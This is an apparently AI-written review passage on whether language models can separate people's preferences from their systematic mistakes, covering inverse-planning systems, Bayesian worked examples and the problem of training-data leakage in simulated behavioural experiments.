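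Every model received the same records and questions, so missing information about the person does not explain Chiron's lead on individuals. Chiron was trained on about a million examples of how such records relate to people's later answers. Much of what it learned seems tied to particular questionnaires. Its accuracy was 0.522, compared with 0.425 for the best rival, on the kinds of data used for this part of the training, but 0.391 compared with 0.370 on the four kinds left out. Ye and colleagues compared Chiron only with other language models, so some of its lead may also come from learning which answers are most common. Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the most common answer was hard to beat.

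The artificial data limit what Chiron could learn about people. The edited respondents match real groups in their averages and spread, but no real person gave those combinations of answers. Language models also wrote many of the personal stories used to teach Chiron about traits and turned real blog posts into some of the questions about individuals' habits.

Neither test shows whether Chiron gives the right probabilities for one person's repeated choices. The individual test counts exact matches, so a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 can score the same as one that gives it 0.95. The group training rewards the right proportions, but 70% of a group could choose A either because each member chooses it 70% of the time or because 70% of the members always choose it.

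## Can a language model separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make?

Language models can often infer what someone wants when that person acts sensibly on what they know. There is little evidence that models can do this when someone's choices systematically work against their own goals, because most tests have used real or simulated people who chose reasonably given their beliefs. Like people, models also tend to assume that the choices they are interpreting were rational.

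### Two ways to use the model

One way to infer a preference with a language model is to list what a person might want, have the model estimate how likely the observed choice would be under each possibility, and combine the estimates with Bayes' rule. The language model then serves only as the rationality model. The other way is to describe the choice and ask the model directly what the person wants.

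With chocolate in reach on the counter, the person ate it on eight evenings out of ten. The observer writes three descriptions of this person and asks a model how likely each choice would be. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Description | Takes chocolate in the evening | Orders fruit a week ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers fruit, but is impulsive | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Prefers fruit, and has good self-control | 0.2 | 0.8 |
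| Prefers chocolate | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If all three descriptions start out equally likely, the ten evenings make the fruit-lover with self-control 4,096 times less likely than either of the others, which remain equally likely. With no chocolate at hand, the person then orders a snack for delivery in a week and picks fruit. The impulsive fruit-lover is 3.5 times as likely as the chocolate-lover to make this order (0.7 / 0.2), so the odds between them move from even to 3.5 to 1. A second order for fruit would raise the odds to about 12 to 1. If the first order had been for chocolate, the odds would have been about 2.7 to 1 (0.8 / 0.3) in favor of the chocolate-lover.

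Unlike more evenings, the order helps because it comes from a situation in which impulse matters less.

If the observer asks directly, a model might answer that the person would rather eat fruit but gives in when chocolate is nearby. This method doesn't require a list of candidates, and it can draw on what the model has learned about how people judge one another's mistakes. But the observer has to trust that the model considered the right alternatives, weighed the evidence correctly and used a sound standard for what counts as a mistake. If the answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which of these steps failed. With the first method, the observer can see that the answer depends on the 0.7 and the 0.2, and can check those numbers against what people do.

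### Where the estimates can go wrong

The first method works only if the model changes its predictions by the right amount when the description changes. If it ignores the word "impulsive" and gives the first fruit-lover a 0.2 probability of taking chocolate in the evening, the ten evenings favour a preference for chocolate by 4,096 to 1. Seven orders for fruit would then be needed to reverse the conclusion.

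Such a failure is plausible because the strongest models in Liu and colleagues' gambling study predicted that people would nearly always take the option with the higher expected value. Sun and colleagues found that models' sensitivity to price does not shift as people's does, and they advise caution in using models to predict how people's choices respond to changed conditions. An observer who compares the probability of one choice under several goals relies on such a prediction.

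Irrelevant details can also change the probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model chooses with a single token, that token is selected by the Boltzmann formula, which economists also use for noisy choice. The model's raw scores for the options can therefore be treated as utilities. The models' choices were coherent about economic content but also depended on features of the menu that should not matter. That study concerns what models choose for themselves, but predictions about people come from the same kind of scores. If a change of wording raised the chocolate-lover's chance of ordering fruit from 0.2 to 0.4, each fruit order would favour the fruit-lover by only 1.75 to 1, and the odds after three orders would be 5 to 1 instead of 43 to 1. Averaging over several wordings can reduce this problem, unless they all bias the estimate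 in the same direction.

The true explanation may also be missing from the list. For example, the snack order might go on a sheet that colleagues can see, and half of all chocolate-lovers might want to look healthy and would order fruit with probability 0.9. Chocolate-lovers as a group would then order fruit with probability 0.55, and the odds that the person is a fruit-lover would fall from 3.5:1 to 1.3:1. Applying Bayes' rule would not reveal the missing explanation, because the rule only compares the explanations on the list.

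A harder problem is that two descriptions can fit every choice equally well. Someone might want fruit when planning and chocolate when it is in front of them, and regard neither wish as a mistake. This person behaves exactly like the impulsive fruit-lover, so the model should assign the same probabilities to their choices under either description, and observing more orders cannot separate the two. Calling the fruit-lover "impulsive" assumes that the evening choices are mistakes, a normative assumption that the observer has to supply.

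### Language models in inverse planning

Cognitive scientists call the first method inverse planning when the candidates include a person's beliefs as well as their goals. In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) built BIP-ALM, a system that uses a language model to estimate the likelihoods. They tested it on 600 questions about videos of a simulated person searching an apartment for an everyday object. Each question offered two answers, such as that the person wants a cupcake or a wine glass.

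BIP-ALM first turns the video and an accompanying text into a list of objects, places and actions. It then gives a small language model the situation, a possible goal and a possible belief, and reads off the probability of the action that the person took. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole sequence shows which answer fits better:

odds of goal 1 over goal 2 = product over all steps of P(action | goal 1, belief) / P(action | goal 2, belief)

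In one example, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it without taking anything. Opening the oven was slightly more likely if she wanted a plate, because there was one inside. Closing it was more likely if she wanted a salmon, which was not inside. Together, the two actions favour the salmon by 1.32 to 1.

The best version of BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for people. GPT-4V, which answered the questions directly, scored 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On questions like the one about Karen, it was right only 4% of the time. Jin and colleagues suspect that its answers reflected an assumption that the goal had to be something inside the container.

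Much of this success came from fine-tuning. The researchers had trained BIP-ALM's language models on 1,000 videos of other simulated people, labeled with those people's true goals and beliefs.

| Language model in BIP-ALM | All questions | Questions like Karen's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, pretrained only | 65.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 75.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 2, pretrained only | 59.7% | 29.3% |
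| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 72.0% |

Even without fine-tuning, these models of 6 and 7 billion parameters did better when used to estimate how likely actions were than the much larger GPT-4V did when asked the questions directly. But they were usually wrong when someone closed a container without taking anything, so pretraining had not taught them to predict this simple behaviour well. A planning program generated the behaviour in both the training videos and the test, so the fine-tuned models may have learned how that program acts more than how people act.

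The simulated people made mistakes only because they didn't know something. A person who wanted wine might open a fridge that contained none, which was sensible if they believed the wine was there. They saw everything in a room except what was shut away, and they planned their searches competently. A real person who wanted a plate might open the oven, look straight past the plate and close the door. Nobody in the benchmark does this, so a system can score well by treating every departure from a goal as evidence for another goal.

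Jin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with real behaviour. Three people steered a figure around two new apartments towards assigned goals, which produced 120 questions. BIP-ALM's best score was 77%, about the same as before. This shows that the method does not depend on the simulated people's exact movements. However, people have few chances to make systematic mistakes when finding an object in a kitchen, and the scores do not measure how the system handled any they made.

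### One model used both ways

BIP-ALM and GPT-4V differ in both model and method, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the method. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by using GPT-4o for both methods. In its system, GPT-4o proposes possible goals and beliefs, discards the unlikely ones and estimates each probability that Bayes' rule requires. If the result is too uncertain, the system adds another mental variable, such as what the person saw, or looks further back in time.

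| Test | GPT-4o asked directly | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, household searches | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM, interactions between people | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| BigToM, short stories about beliefs | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| Average of five tests | 63.4% | 80.9% |

Breaking the inference into small predictions worked much better for GPT-4o than asking it for the answer directly, especially when the descriptions were long. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap may be smaller for current models. The test on household searches uses Jin and colleagues' simulated people, so it has the same limits as their benchmark.

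AutoToM's rule for choosing a description of the person would cause trouble for someone who makes systematic errors. It prefers the description with the highest value of

−(uncertainty about the answer) − (cost of each extra variable)

Suppose the observer of the snacks could either ignore impulse or include it. Ignoring it gives odds of 4,096 to 1 after ten evenings, which leaves almost no uncertainty. Including it adds a variable and leaves the two preferences equally likely, which is the greatest uncertainty possible between two answers. Under the rule, the observer would ignore impulse and reach a confident conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. This choice doesn't arise in practice because AutoToM can add only goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other people's minds, none of which describes a bias. Zhang and colleagues state openly that they assume the person acts rationally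 given those variables.

They also report that GPT-4o sometimes proposed irrelevant candidates and estimated likelihoods poorly when several candidates were similar. The second problem matters for separating wants from mistakes because the rival explanations are often similar. "Prefers fruit but is impulsive" and "prefers chocolate but feels guilty" differ by a few words and predict many of the same choices.

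Other systems avoid searching for candidate explanations. According to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), BIP-ALM and a related system called LIMP were evaluated only on multiple-choice questions, and BIP-ALM takes its candidates from the answer choices, which always include the right explanation. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) introduced LIMP, which extends the approach to several people at once. LIMP estimates how likely each person's actions and remarks would be given what they believe, whether they want to help or hinder someone, and what they think the other person wants.

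Larger models seem to help. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) applied the same kind of inference with models of 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that accuracy rose with size. It steered these models with smaller ones trained on simulated household behaviour, so the people whose minds they inferred were still simulated by the planning program.

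Some researchers do without the fixed list. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model generates possible preferences before it sees the person act, represents the situation from the person's point of view, and estimates how likely each action is under each preference. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar method for a robot that builds a structure with a person without knowing the person's target. The model predicts what the person would do under each possible target, and the robot updates its estimate of the target as the person places blocks, removes them or sends messages. Errors matter here because a removed block may mean either that the person wants a different structure or that they put the block in the wrong place.

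### Leaving mistakes to a formula

Another approach uses the language model only to propose goals and calculates the likelihood with a formula. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), the language model reads a description of a situation and lists possible goals, beliefs and costs. The program then assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational.

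*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) takes a similar approach with robots that learn a chore from one to three demonstrations. A model that handles images and text writes short programs describing what the demonstrator might have intended, such as putting the utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A planner scores each program by how rational the demonstration would be if the demonstrator had that intention. The robot then carries out the highest-scoring program in a new scene. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than that of systems that used the model without this scoring.

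The planner allows for a demonstrator who chooses a poor plan or carries out a good one clumsily. It models both kinds of mistake with the Boltzmann formula, so it doesn't account for systematic mistakes. This is adequate when someone deliberately shows a robot how to fill a pot. But if the demonstrator has a bad habit, for example always picking up the spatula first for no reason, the robot could mistake the habit for part of the task.

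These systems use language models to generate goals that a person might have, which the models seem to do well. But an observer that relies on the Boltzmann formula doesn't benefit from anything the language model has learned about human error.

### Producing mistakes on request

Language models can produce systematic mistakes when the description calls for them. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to complete sentences about people in four well-known economic and psychological situations. They then trained a small network on ten answers for each case to behave the same way.

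In one of these games, two people have bet $5 and can bet another $5 before settling up. The second bet favours the winner of the first. If that person has a 60% chance of winning again, they gain an average of $1 from the second bet and the other person loses an average of $1. If both want money, the first winner should accept the bet and the loser should refuse. The table shows how often GPT-4's characters accepted.

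| Winner's chance in the second bet | Winner accepts | Loser accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 100% |
| 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% |

At 60%, the losers chased their losses and half of the winners played safe, as prospect theory predicts. Both patterns disappeared when the odds became bad enough. An observer could use GPT-4's figures as likelihoods. Under a rational model, a loser who accepts the bet at 60% must not care much about money, or must enjoy gambling. Under GPT-4's figures, a loser who wants money would also accept, so accepting is no longer evidence against wanting money. Ten answers are too few to rely on, because even ten acceptances out of ten are compatible with a true rate well below 100%.

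In the game closest to the snack example, a student who loves films has four days to write a report, and writing it means missing one film. The films improve each day, so the student should write on the first day and miss only the mediocre one. GPT-4 was more likely to have students with high grades do this, while those with lower grades tended to put the report off and miss a better film. GPT-4 therefore produced a mistake relative to a stated goal, and an observer needs a likelihood that can account for such mistakes.

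Coletta and colleagues used the model only to imitate behaviour, not to infer what anyone wanted. Another of their games shows why inferring preferences would be difficult. One player offers a responder part of $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. As the responder, GPT-4 rejected very low offers, which they consider irrational because the players' reward is money. But a responder who would rather lose a dollar than accept unfair treatment makes no mistake by refusing. GPT-4 can imitate refusals accurately whether they are mistakes or reflect a preference for fairness, and it rejected more offers when told that the responder cared a lot about fairness.

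### Interpreting choices as people do

Liu and colleagues tested the direct method in the second half of their study of how much rationality language models assume in people. They used an experiment by Jern and colleagues (2017), in which participants saw 47 choices that somebody else had made. Each time, the person had picked a group of items that included an item X over other groups. Participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. They did this once for candies, which people want, and once for electric shocks, which people want to avoid.

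A rational observer treats these two cases differently. Suppose each candy is worth either 1 or 3 to the person, with equal probability, and each shock is worth either −1 or −3. Suppose also that the person is Boltzmann-rational with b = 1. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities that X has the higher of its two possible values.

| Observed choice | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| X, with no alternative | 50% | 50% |
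| X instead of A | 69% | 69% |
| X instead of A and B together | 78% | 57% |

Giving up two candies for one is strong evidence of liking it, but almost anyone would take one shock instead of two.

Liu and colleagues had five language models compare the choices two at a time, which took 1,081 comparisons for each ranking. The next table shows the rank correlations for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. The rational model has two versions, and the table shows results for whichever fits better in each case.

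| | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| People and the rational model | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o and the rational model | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o and people | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Reasoning made a large difference. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, its answers had a correlation with people's of only 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks. Larger models also tended to agree more closely with people than smaller ones.

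The correlation of 0.97 measures agreement with human observers, not accuracy, which couldn't be measured because nobody knew how much the person in the experiment liked each candy. People interpret others as nearly rational, even though their own choices often are not. A model that interprets choices as people do will therefore make the same error and treat some mistakes as preferences.

In the study, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose rationally, and it drew conclusions from their choices as if they had. Its predictions and inferences were consistent because both relied on the same wrong assumption. Asking the model directly and using it to supply likelihoods could therefore give the same wrong answer, so agreement between the two methods would be weak evidence that either is right.

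The result is less damaging than it may seem, for two reasons. First, nothing in the experiment hinted that anyone was hurried, tempted or misinformed. Without such a hint, it is reasonable to assume that people choose competently. The experiment shows what models assume by default, but not whether they would revise that assumption if told that the candy was within reach and the fruit was not. Second, GPT-4o was closer to people than to the rational model when the two differed, as they did most for shocks. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may share some of people's shortcuts for interpreting choices. If so, they may also share some of people's ability to notice errors, although this experiment could not show it.

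Assuming that choices are rational can be useful when people choose in order to communicate. Someone who points at a candy expects the onlooker to assume that they want it. Liu and colleagues propose training separate models to match human expectations and human behaviour. An observer who needs to know how likely a choice is, given a person's preferences, needs a model trained to match behaviour. Most of the evidence that language models understand people concerns their agreement with human expectations.

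### Finding situations where the mistake disappears

The snack order helped because it removed the temptation, and the same idea applies to other mistakes. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work. A user may reject a suggestion because it is bad or because it is too much trouble to check. In their model, the probability of acceptance is

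P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(V − ρg(d))))

Here V is how much the change would improve the work in the user's view, d is how far the suggestion departs from the current version, and g(d) is the effort of checking a change of that size. ρ sets how much that effort matters to this user, and κ sets how decisively they respond.

Suppose κ is 1 and the burden grows with the square of the distance. One writer would gain 2 from a complete rewrite but has a burden of 3 in checking it. Another can check it without effort but thinks it makes the text worse by 1. Both accept it with probability 0.27, so a rejection doesn't show which writer the assistant is dealing with. If the assistant instead offers a change half as large, the first writer gains 1 against a burden of 0.75 and accepts with probability 0.56. The second loses 0.5 and accepts with probability 0.38. An acceptance now favours the first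 writer by about 1.5 to 1.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the suggestion that reveals most about a user's burden is one the user will probably reject. An assistant that always seeks approval will therefore learn less about why people reject suggestions. Zhu and colleagues wrote the formula by hand and tested it on simulated users. A language model could replace the formula only if its predictions reflected how much harder a long rewrite is to check than a short one.

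Another way to separate wants from mistakes is to estimate both together across several situations. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They knew the intended wants because they wrote them into the prompt, giving language models 24 different sets of priorities over their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflict, including one about sharing a limited resource.

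In such a game, a player may take too much out of selfishness or because they look only one round ahead. The researchers' formula allows for both by combining weights on the four aims with numbers for discounting, short-sighted planning, noise, repetition of earlier moves and occasional lapses. Suppose a player who cares about the resource takes a large share 90% of the time when looking one round ahead, and 20% of the time when planning to the end. If they are short-sighted in half of the rounds and plan to the end in the rest, they take a large share 55% of the time. An observer who assumed perfect planning would greatly underestimate how much the player cares about the resource.

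Allowing for imperfect decisions predicted unseen choices better than assuming optimal planning did. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, with discrepancies that depended on the aim, the model and the game. The match gives some support to the first method, because it suggests that describing someone's goals to a model changes its choices in roughly the right way. The discrepancies are harder to interpret, because either the models did not fully adopt the priorities they were given or the formula treated some of their errors as preferences. The players were language models, so their mistakes may differ from people's.

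Abels and colleagues also tried to measure the priorities with 15 standard tests, each of which isolates one or a few aims. The results did not consistently predict how the models played, but a formula fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. This gives observers a reason to prefer records of choices in which several wants compete, rather than answers to simple questions about each want.

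### Recognising a mistake

Few studies have directly tested whether models can tell that a choice was a mistake. Questions about false beliefs come closest. In one story from the BigToM test, a monkey damages some roses while the florist isn't looking, and the florist then uses them in a bouquet. A model that infers she still believes the roses are fresh can explain why she acts against her own aim. AutoToM answered 87% of BigToM's questions correctly. But mistakes caused by ignorance are the easiest to recognize, because the story states the fact that the person doesn't know. An impulsive or badly reasoned choice may involve no missing fact.

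Other work uses language models to look for biases in what people write. *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2025) develops prompts for this purpose and cites a 2024 study by Atreides and Kelley in which language models reliably detected 188 kinds of bias in text, including confirmation bias and circular reasoning. This suggests that models can recognize many forms of bad reasoning in written arguments. But someone who takes chocolate from the counter leaves no argument to examine, and even when a person gives a bad argument for a choice, the choice itself may be good.

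*BehaviorBench*, a collection of tests by Huang and colleagues, includes inference about people as well as prediction of their behaviour. The inference tasks are to estimate personality scores from a person's age, gender and other details or from their remaining scores, and to estimate age from personality. None of them requires a model to judge what a person wanted from a choice or whether the choice served that aim.

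A direct test would have to include deliberate choices that look like mistakes, such as the father losing his queen to his daughter on purpose. Otherwise, a model could score well by calling every inferior choice an error. The test would also need to include the same move in different situations, so that the right answer depends on what the player was trying to do.

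## Are the models predicting people or repeating published experiments?

Recent language models can forecast the results of economics studies published after their training data ended, so they do more than repeat published experiments. But reproducing a famous bias is weak evidence that a model has learned how people make mistakes in general. Papers, textbooks and blog posts describe these biases, often with the exact questions and the usual answers, so a model may give a human-like answer because its training data described the experiment.

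### Three kinds of leakage

Leakage, the presence of test material or reports of its results in a model's training text, can take three forms. In item recall, the model has memorized the wording of a question, such as Kahneman and Tversky's about whether to give up $500 or gamble, and can complete it from the first few words. In result recall, the model has memorized the finding, in this case that most people gambled. In recognition, the model is given an unpublished problem, perhaps about a farmer who may lose part of a harvest, identifies it as a framing experiment, and gives the answer that such experiments usually produce.

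Item recall alone doesn't inflate a score, because the question doesn't contain people's answers. Result recall makes a model look accurate on published problems but doesn't help with new ones. Recognition helps with new problems as long as people behave as the textbooks describe, but it fails when a situation only looks like a famous experiment. For example, an observer whose model had learned to expect loss aversion everywhere would attribute every refusal of a fair bet to loss aversion, even when the person refused because they needed the money for rent.

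### Telling a model which experiment it is in

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether language models recognize classic experiments by running the experiments on them in four versions. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. In the conformity experiment, five scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question before the model answered. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In every row, 0 means no bias.

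| Bias | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. When the model conformed, it sometimes stated the correct answer and then said it would follow the group. It also conformed more than twice as often as people do in the textbook version, so it was not simply repeating the published rate. The framing effect was larger with invented content, which recall of the original result can't explain. The model seems to have learned what such experiments are supposed to show.

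With anchoring, by contrast, the model ignored irrelevant numbers when it knew the answer and copied them almost exactly when the question was about an invented quantity. Copying may be sensible when the prompt contains no other information. People fall between these extremes, since an irrelevant number sways them even when they know something about the subject.

A model told that it is taking part in a conformity experiment may also treat the name as an instruction to conform. Bose did not test whether a wrong name would produce the wrong bias, which would help to distinguish following a label from identifying an experiment. Only the conformity test included other models, and naming the experiment had almost no effect on the two Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials when the prompt also described the model as cooperative, but this fell to 4% with invented content, as we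 would expect if the model was recalling the original experiment.

A model may recognize an experiment even if the prompt doesn't name it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a test of six models on the instructions from 576 studies that simulated groups of people with language models. The models correctly inferred the purpose of the simulation in 65.2% of cases.

Recognizing an experiment doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce its result either. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate an experiment that told Americans that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. When asked about the experiment, the model recognized it in all 20 attempts but never gave the 79% figure. In the simulation, the message changed participants' beliefs about other people by 0.065 standard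 deviations, compared with 0.351 in the real experiment.

The same dispute has arisen over groups of language models that develop shared conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may recognize a coordination game and reproduce its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that leakage can spoil some experiments but denies that it rules out new group behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that people can show a form of leakage, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games. A model trained on texts about game theory may therefore predict economics students well but other people badly.

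### Recall of personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires allow a more direct check, because their items and scoring rules are public. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They asked the models to reconstruct items from their numbers, fill in missing keywords, match items to traits, score possible answers, and choose answers that would produce a given score.

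| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reconstructed items to the originals | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a description of the trait |
| Missing keywords restored | 39% | 79% | – |
| Matching items to traits (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Error in scoring answers | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
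| Error in reaching a given score | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that the popular questionnaires show strong contamination. The evidence for item recall is good for GPT-5 but weak for the average model, whose reconstructions resembled the originals no more than a general description of the trait did. A model could score high on matching items to traits without remembering the questionnaire, because anyone who knows what extraversion means can connect it with an item about being reserved. A control test with newly written items would show how much of the performance came from understanding the words.

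A model's familiarity with how a questionnaire is scored could still distort its simulations of people. A model that can tell which items measure extraversion may answer all of them like a typical extravert, whereas real people answer less consistently. Good results on a well-known questionnaire are therefore poor evidence that a model could predict what the person it simulates would do at a party.

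### Copying a bias from a report

Reports about people can also change what a model chooses for itself. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, running each model 100 times per condition. They first told the models about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which had the same value. In one condition, they said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and so gave up money to get Tenits. The models then chose between a sure amount in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

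The models tended to adopt the reported preference. When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of runs took it in the currency people favoured but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, half the lottery's expected value, 17% still did.

In the second study, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This reveals no preference for Tenits, because people who cared only about money would make the same choice. The models still favoured Tenits, by about as much as in the first study. The effect was d = 0.72, while the paper gives both 0.61 and 0.82 for the first study. In every run, GPT-4o wrote that people liked one currency more.

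The inference was illogical, but the prompt encouraged it with the words "people tend to treat them differently" just before the list of choices. Many people might have drawn the same conclusion, and the study had no human comparison group. The result still matters for inferring preferences, because an observer who asked these models what the choices revealed would have got a confident answer that the evidence did not support.

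The other two studies concerned loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih described a fictitious experiment in which people could accept or refuse a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. The description varied in whether the participants were loss averse or gain seeking, and in whether there were 10,583 of them or 43. Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models the same choices and estimated λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, from the point where a model stopped accepting the toss. For example, if it accepted a loss of $4 but refused one of $5, λ was the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

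Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after reading about loss-averse people and about 0.93 after reading about gain-seeking people. GPT-4o's averages were about 1.24 and 1.07. The size of the experiment made almost no difference, although a 60% majority among 43 people could easily be chance.

In the last study, the models read one of three real papers that pool earlier research on loss aversion, then decided whether to accept the coin tosses. Both models read the abstracts, and GPT-4o also read the full papers in a separate test. The papers treat loss aversion as a bias but differ on its strength. The table shows the two extremes.

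| Paper the model read | λ reported for people | GPT-4o, abstract | GPT-4o, full paper | Qwen, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2024) | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| Yechiam and Zeif (2025) | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

A third paper, with a reported λ of 1.31, produced results between these extremes. The models showed loss aversion even when it was called a bias, and its strength tracked the λ reported in the paper they had read. But the prompt told them to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following that instruction rather than copying the bias. The study with the fictitious experiment found copying without such an instruction, but the behaviour wasn't labelled a bias. Neither study therefore shows that a model will adopt a labelled bias without being told to rely on the source.

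All four studies put the report in the prompt, so they don't show what models learn from similar reports during pretraining. A prompt can dominate an answer, whereas each training document changes the model only slightly. Without a paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's λ was only 1.09. Its training text almost certainly contained many statements that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, so training on those statements did not have the same effect as putting them in the prompt. Later training as an assistant may have suppressed the effect, and the study included no base models to check this.

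### When leakage invalidates a test

Leakage invalidates a test when it makes a model look better than it would be on the cases that the researcher cares about. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state the condition precisely. It depends on the ratio

P(text is in the training data | researcher chose it) / P(text is in the training data)

A test is unbiased if this ratio is 1 for every text, or if its departures from 1 are unrelated to how well the model predicts.

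Suppose a model's negative log-likelihood is 0.50 on decision problems described in its training text and 0.65 on others. A researcher wants to use the model on everyday decisions, 10% of which are described in the training text, but tests it on well-known problems, 80% of which are described there. The test score would be 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53, while the score on everyday decisions would be 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.635. Testing more well-known problems would make the estimate of 0.53 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.635.

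Ludwig and colleagues looked for leakage by giving GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress. It completed 344 of them exactly. It also predicted whether a bill would pass the House with 91% accuracy, but this isn't very informative, because always predicting failure would have been right 93% of the time. Exact completion is strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but failure to complete a text doesn't show that it was absent, because a model can benefit from reading something without memorizing it.

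Telling the model to ignore what it had learned did not solve the problem. When Ludwig and colleagues told GPT-4o not to use information from after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330 bill descriptions exactly. In a test on 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

Few studies that simulate people have checked for leakage, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a review of 53 studies comparing language models with people, in which only one study tested the models on new scenarios and compared their predictions with human ones. That study was an earlier version of Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' work on predicting survey experiments.

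### Forecasting results that nobody has released

Studies that test language models on published experiments report high accuracy. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), models correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. But the models could have been trained on such papers, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether they predicted the results or recalled them.

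Experiments whose results were unreleased when a model was trained are a better test. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models without web access to forecast effects from the plans that economists had registered before their studies. The results became public after the models' stated training cutoffs. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its average squared error was 0.021, measured in squared standard deviations of the outcomes, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

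Many real effects are small, so it is important to compare GPT-4's predictions with a prediction of no effect. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. In 58 of 156 comparisons, the predicted effect was statistically equivalent to the human one within 0.2 standard deviations. Predicting no effect would also have passed this test in 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 predicted how people respond, because a model that ignored the experimental treatment would have passed only about 1.6 such comparisons by chance.

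Vivalt's results are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat findings they have read. But the forecasts are of average effects on groups, and the studies cover subjects such as banning phones in schools. A model could forecast many of these effects from similar earlier studies without being able to predict which mistakes an individual will make. Registered plans can also contain results from pilot studies. The results therefore show that models can generalize about social interventions, but not that they have a general model of human error.

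### How researchers can reduce leakage

Computer programs can generate problems that nobody has written about, such as gambles with random payoffs and odds. A model can't recall published results for these problems, but it can still recognize a gambling experiment because the new gambles look like the old ones. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a new game, which would be harder to recognize, although people would need time to learn the rules.

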